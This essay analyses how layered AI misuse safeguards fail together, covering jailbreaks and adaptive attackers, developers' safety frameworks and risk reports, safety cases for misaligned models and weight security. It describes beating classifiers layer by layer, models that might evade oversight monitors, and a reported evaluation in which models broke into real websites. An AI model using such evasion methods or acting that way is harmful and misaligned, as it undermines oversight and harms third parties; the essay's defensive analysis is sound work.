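Suppose a developer uses an input classifier, the model's trained refusal and an output classifier to prevent dangerous answers. Each layer misses 1% of harmful attempts when tested alone (an invented figure). If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attempt gets past all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

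Suppose the attempts that fool the input classifier are mostly unusual, such as requests in a rare language, and each later layer misses half of those that reach it. The combined miss rate is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the 0.0001% expected if the three layers each missed 1% independently.

| | Independent layers | Layers with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the input classifier misses | 1% | 1% |
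| Share of those that the trained refusal misses | 1% | 50% |
| Share of the remainder that the output classifier misses | 1% | 50% |
| Combined miss rate | 0.0001% | 0.25% |
| Chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts | 0.1% | 92% |

Testing each safeguard separately would not show whether they fail on the same requests. The trained refusal can miss half of the unusual requests and still miss only 1% overall, if unusual requests are rare and it stops nearly all the ordinary ones. If each of the three safeguards misses 1% of the same attempts, the developer can be sure only that the combination misses no more than 1%, because a successful attempt has to get past all three. Any stronger claim depends on how much their failures overlap, and language models often make the same mistakes.

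### Attempts that build on one another

The 92% in the table assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts rarely are. If a classifier always classifies the same text the same way, sending one request 1,000 times leaves the chance of success at 0.25%. A developer can also suspend an account after a few blocked requests.

An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the table suggests. An attacker guessing blindly would need a million attempts on average to get past three independent layers. But if the replies reveal which layer blocked a request, and the attacker can keep the wording that beat one layer while working on the next, each layer takes about 100 attempts, or about 300 in all. Independence gives little protection against this attacker unless the developer also hides which layer blocked the request.

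Attackers also share jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get around a model's safeguards. Once someone publishes one that works, thousands of people can succeed with it on the same day, so the average miss rate from earlier tests becomes a poor guide to the risk.

### What the developers' frameworks require

Anthropic's list of changes to its safety policy (2026) includes an October 2024 plan for four layers of safeguards: access controls, classifiers that act immediately, slower monitoring, and a procedure for detecting and fixing jailbreaks. Anthropic designed each layer to catch misuse that the earlier ones miss. This is the right aim, but the plan includes no estimate of how often a later layer would succeed.

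In one arrangement in the plan, for example, a small model would use little compute to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a larger model for closer analysis. This can reduce false alarms, but it cannot catch more misuse than the small model does alone, because the larger model never receives conversations that the small one classifies as harmless.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what developers should be able to show as their models become more capable.

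| Capability | Attacker considered | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Neither use of the product nor theft of the model makes them significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars | The same, to a higher standard |
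| Acting with wide access inside important organisations | The model itself | It will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating the work of top research teams | State-backed users, malicious insiders and the model itself | None of them will cause a catastrophe, even allowing for evidence the model may have manipulated |

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own plans include bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. By the time its models can automate top-level research, it wants its internal testers to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined.

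The standard of proof is "a strong argument". The policy sets no maximum probability of harm and no rule for how much credit to give a second safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

OpenAI's December 2025 strategy, as Bloomberg Government summarised it, was to reduce risk through a "layered safety stack". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes several arguments a developer can make about malicious users. The model may refuse to help them, monitoring may stop them before they do serious harm, or the developer may give access only to people it trusts. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence that the safeguards work. The framework has no formula for combining these arguments.

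In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August, the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. The review must show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For its most advanced research capabilities, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use. The framework also recommends a level of security against theft for each capability. Like the other two companies' frameworks, it does not set a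 numerical target for what the safeguards must achieve together.

### The figures Anthropic has published

Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the overall ratings are phrases such as "very low". Its published numbers measure narrower things than overall risk.

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for dangerous content according to written rules. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In both cases the model had also been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so the 4.4% already reflects any weakness that this training and the classifiers shared on those attacks. Of the attacks that got past the model's own refusal, about one in 20 also got past the classifiers.

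This result measures how well two safeguards work together, but only against the attacks in the test. Even a 4.4% success rate would give an attacker a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. How much that matters depends on whether the attacker gets one vague answer or a method that works for every question. As Anthropic has pointed out, there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so two developers could report the same miss rate for jailbreaks of very different severity.

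For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions and leave the model's abilities largely intact. It expects an attacker without expert training to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic repeated an earlier estimate that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks of this kind would be available on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer.

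A plant safety function that was out of action 10% to 20% of the time would not reach even SIL 1, except at the very bottom of that range. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Anthropic gave the estimate as an upper limit and knew of no such public jailbreak since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025. But the estimate leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep secret.

If a working jailbreak is available one day in ten on average, that could mean 36 separate days a year or five weeks in a row. By Anthropic's reasoning, the five weeks would be much more useful to someone who needs sustained help. The time it takes to fix a jailbreak therefore matters as much as how often one appears. Anthropic said it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers found privately.

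The February report also considered other routes, including stolen weights, misused exemptions for trusted customers and jailbreaks bought on the black market. Anthropic judged each unlikely and concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk in this category was "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic had overlooked a route around its safeguards that was open at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in its next report, in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and conversed with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious messages.

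For those users, the logging had no chance of catching what the classifiers let through, however well either had performed in tests. Anthropic later had a model search every message the contractors had sent. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps existed. Testing the classifiers could not have revealed this gap, because the classifiers were not running.

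### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. The best-known example for misuse safeguards, by Clymer and colleagues (2025), describes a hypothetical developer that estimates how much effort it takes to get past all the safeguards, and then how many people that effort would deter.

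Testers try to get harmful help from the complete system, with the refusal training, classifiers and account suspensions all working. The developer records how much effort they need and enters it into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the AI system increases expected harm after the safeguards slow some attackers and make others give up. If the estimate is below a limit the developer set in advance, the developer can argue that the remaining risk is low.

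Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project needs 50 dangerous answers. If testers take two hours to get each one, the safeguards add 100 hours of work. If the testers instead find a universal jailbreak after 20 hours and then need only a minute per answer, the safeguards add about 21 hours. The developer does not need to know which layers share the weakness behind the jailbreak, because the measured effort already reflects it. This is the main advantage of testing the whole system over multiplying the miss rates of its parts.

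The method still relies on the testers being at least as capable and persistent as the attackers. thezvi (2026) observes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that the UK's AISI seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. A safety case based only on those other methods would have overstated the protection the safeguards provide.

The effort needed to get past the safeguards can also fall suddenly when someone publishes a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the estimate updated after release, so that the developer can respond before the risk exceeds the limit. AISI's 2025 guidance on evaluating misuse safeguards similarly recommends that a developer state what its safeguards have to achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and use all of this to justify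 its conclusion.

Anthropic already carries out parts of such a programme. In 2025 it listed a bug bounty, paid monitoring of black markets and several options for rapid response among its safeguards. A safety case also needs a check that the safeguards are running everywhere people can use the model, as the contractor platforms show.

Outside reviewers can also find weak points in a developer's argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated R&D. That is a different risk from weapons misuse, but the finding suggests that a developer's own confidence in its argument is weak evidence that the argument is complete.

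### Safety cases for the model's own behaviour

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases covering alignment training, containment and monitoring, the three safeguards that failed in the Hugging Face incident. The proposal therefore covers the right safeguards, but a case that argued for each one separately would repeat the mistake in the three-layer example. A sound case would also have to cover how a containment failure can weaken the other two.

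According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report divides the risk from misaligned models into the probability that a harmful tendency occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. This division is sound, but Anthropic supports the parts mainly with verbal judgements such as "unlikely" and "low".

The claims also depend on one another, so together they add less assurance than the same number of independent claims would. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without anyone noticing. Anthropic accepts that several later claims would fail if this one were wrong, because a model that could hide its behaviour would make both the alignment tests and the monitoring look better than they are.

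Another part of the argument is that a model would probably have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, so the monitors would probably catch it at least once. If the monitors had a 10% chance of detecting each of 50 attempts, and the attempts were independent, they would catch at least one 99.5% of the time. But if the monitors could not detect that type of behaviour, they would miss all 50. Repeated attempts help the defender only if the monitors' mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

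thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, and points to an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Three of those cases involved breaking into real websites, and Anthropic found out only through a large review that events at OpenAI had prompted. This is strong evidence against assuming that many opportunities for detection add up to near-certainty. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's internal monitoring, which covers different activity.

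Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

### Security levels for model weights

Theft of the model's weights bypasses both the classifiers and account monitoring, so it limits how much protection they can provide. If the chance of theft by a dangerous group is 1% a year, cutting the classifiers' miss rate from 0.25% to one in a million would leave that 1% unchanged.

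In 2024, the US research organisation RAND published a scale for this risk in a report on securing AI model weights. Each of the scale's five security levels describes the attackers a developer could probably stop.

| RAND level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
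| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels are not interchangeable with the four in IEC 62443, which describe attackers' resources only in words such as "moderate" and "extensive". RAND gives budgets and team sizes, which makes its levels easier to test against. But RAND's scale covers only the theft of model weights, while IEC 62443 also covers tampering, so a company could reach RAND SL4 and still have monitoring software that is easy to tamper with.

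RAND's security levels, like the IEC levels, don't provide a probability to multiply by, but a developer can use them to check that its safeguards and its security are designed against the same attackers. Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND SL4 once a model can replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. In its own plan for that stage, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones, which thezvi says do not cover attacks by states.

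Anthropic says its models have not reached that stage. It rewrote the threshold in May 2026, and the earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" such attackers. According to The Next Web, the August report accepts that the models may already do that. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it also postponed the point at which Anthropic recommends the stronger security.

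Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describe safety and security in one framework and one report on each model, and consider both when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the code sets out safety and security measures in separate commitments. It calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to get around them and for a stated list of attackers that the security should resist, but it does not prescribe a method for finding a single cause that would defeat both. A developer could satisfy each commitment and still overlook something like the flag that switched off both Anthropic's classifiers and its logging.

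### The objection that the numbers are false precision

Many specialists would object to putting any figure on combined safeguards. The 50% in the three-layer example is invented, attackers change their methods, and successful attacks may be too rare for anyone to estimate a rate. Readers could take a published miss rate of 0.25% to be as reliable as the PFD of a valve, which engineers can check against years of tests. Managers might then relax a safeguard because the risk looked low enough. Safety engineers raise a similar objection to putting attack frequencies into a LOPA.

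The objection is right about figures such as one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than one attempt in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success. Those attempts would also have to resemble the ones real attackers will make, which no developer can promise.

A developer that gives no number but treats three layers as far safer than one is still assuming that the later layers catch most of the attempts the first one misses. If it multiplies the layers' separate miss rates, even informally, it is assuming that the later layers catch 99% of those attempts. Readers cannot dispute that figure if the developer does not write it down.

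Verbal ratings have the same problem. thezvi notes that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium" risk. When Anthropic raised its February rating by one step, nobody outside the company could tell whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

Anthropic's estimates for novel biological weapons are easier to dispute. As thezvi reports them, each potential attacker has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successfully developed weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used. Multiplying these gives a chance between one in 200,000 and one in 500. That range is too wide to support many conclusions, and the figures describe the threat rather than the safeguards. Still, thezvi can say exactly which figures look too low, such as the chance that a large state would try if it expected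 to succeed.

A developer can use numbers in the same way without claiming to know the true miss rate. Suppose it wants the three layers together to miss no more than one attempt in 10,000, and the input classifier misses 1%. The other two layers then have to stop 99% of what gets past it. Testers can collect 300 varied attacks that have beaten the input classifier and run them against the other two layers. If none succeeds, the developer can be about 95% confident that those layers meet the requirement for attacks of that kind. It should repeat the test when attackers find a new kind of attack.
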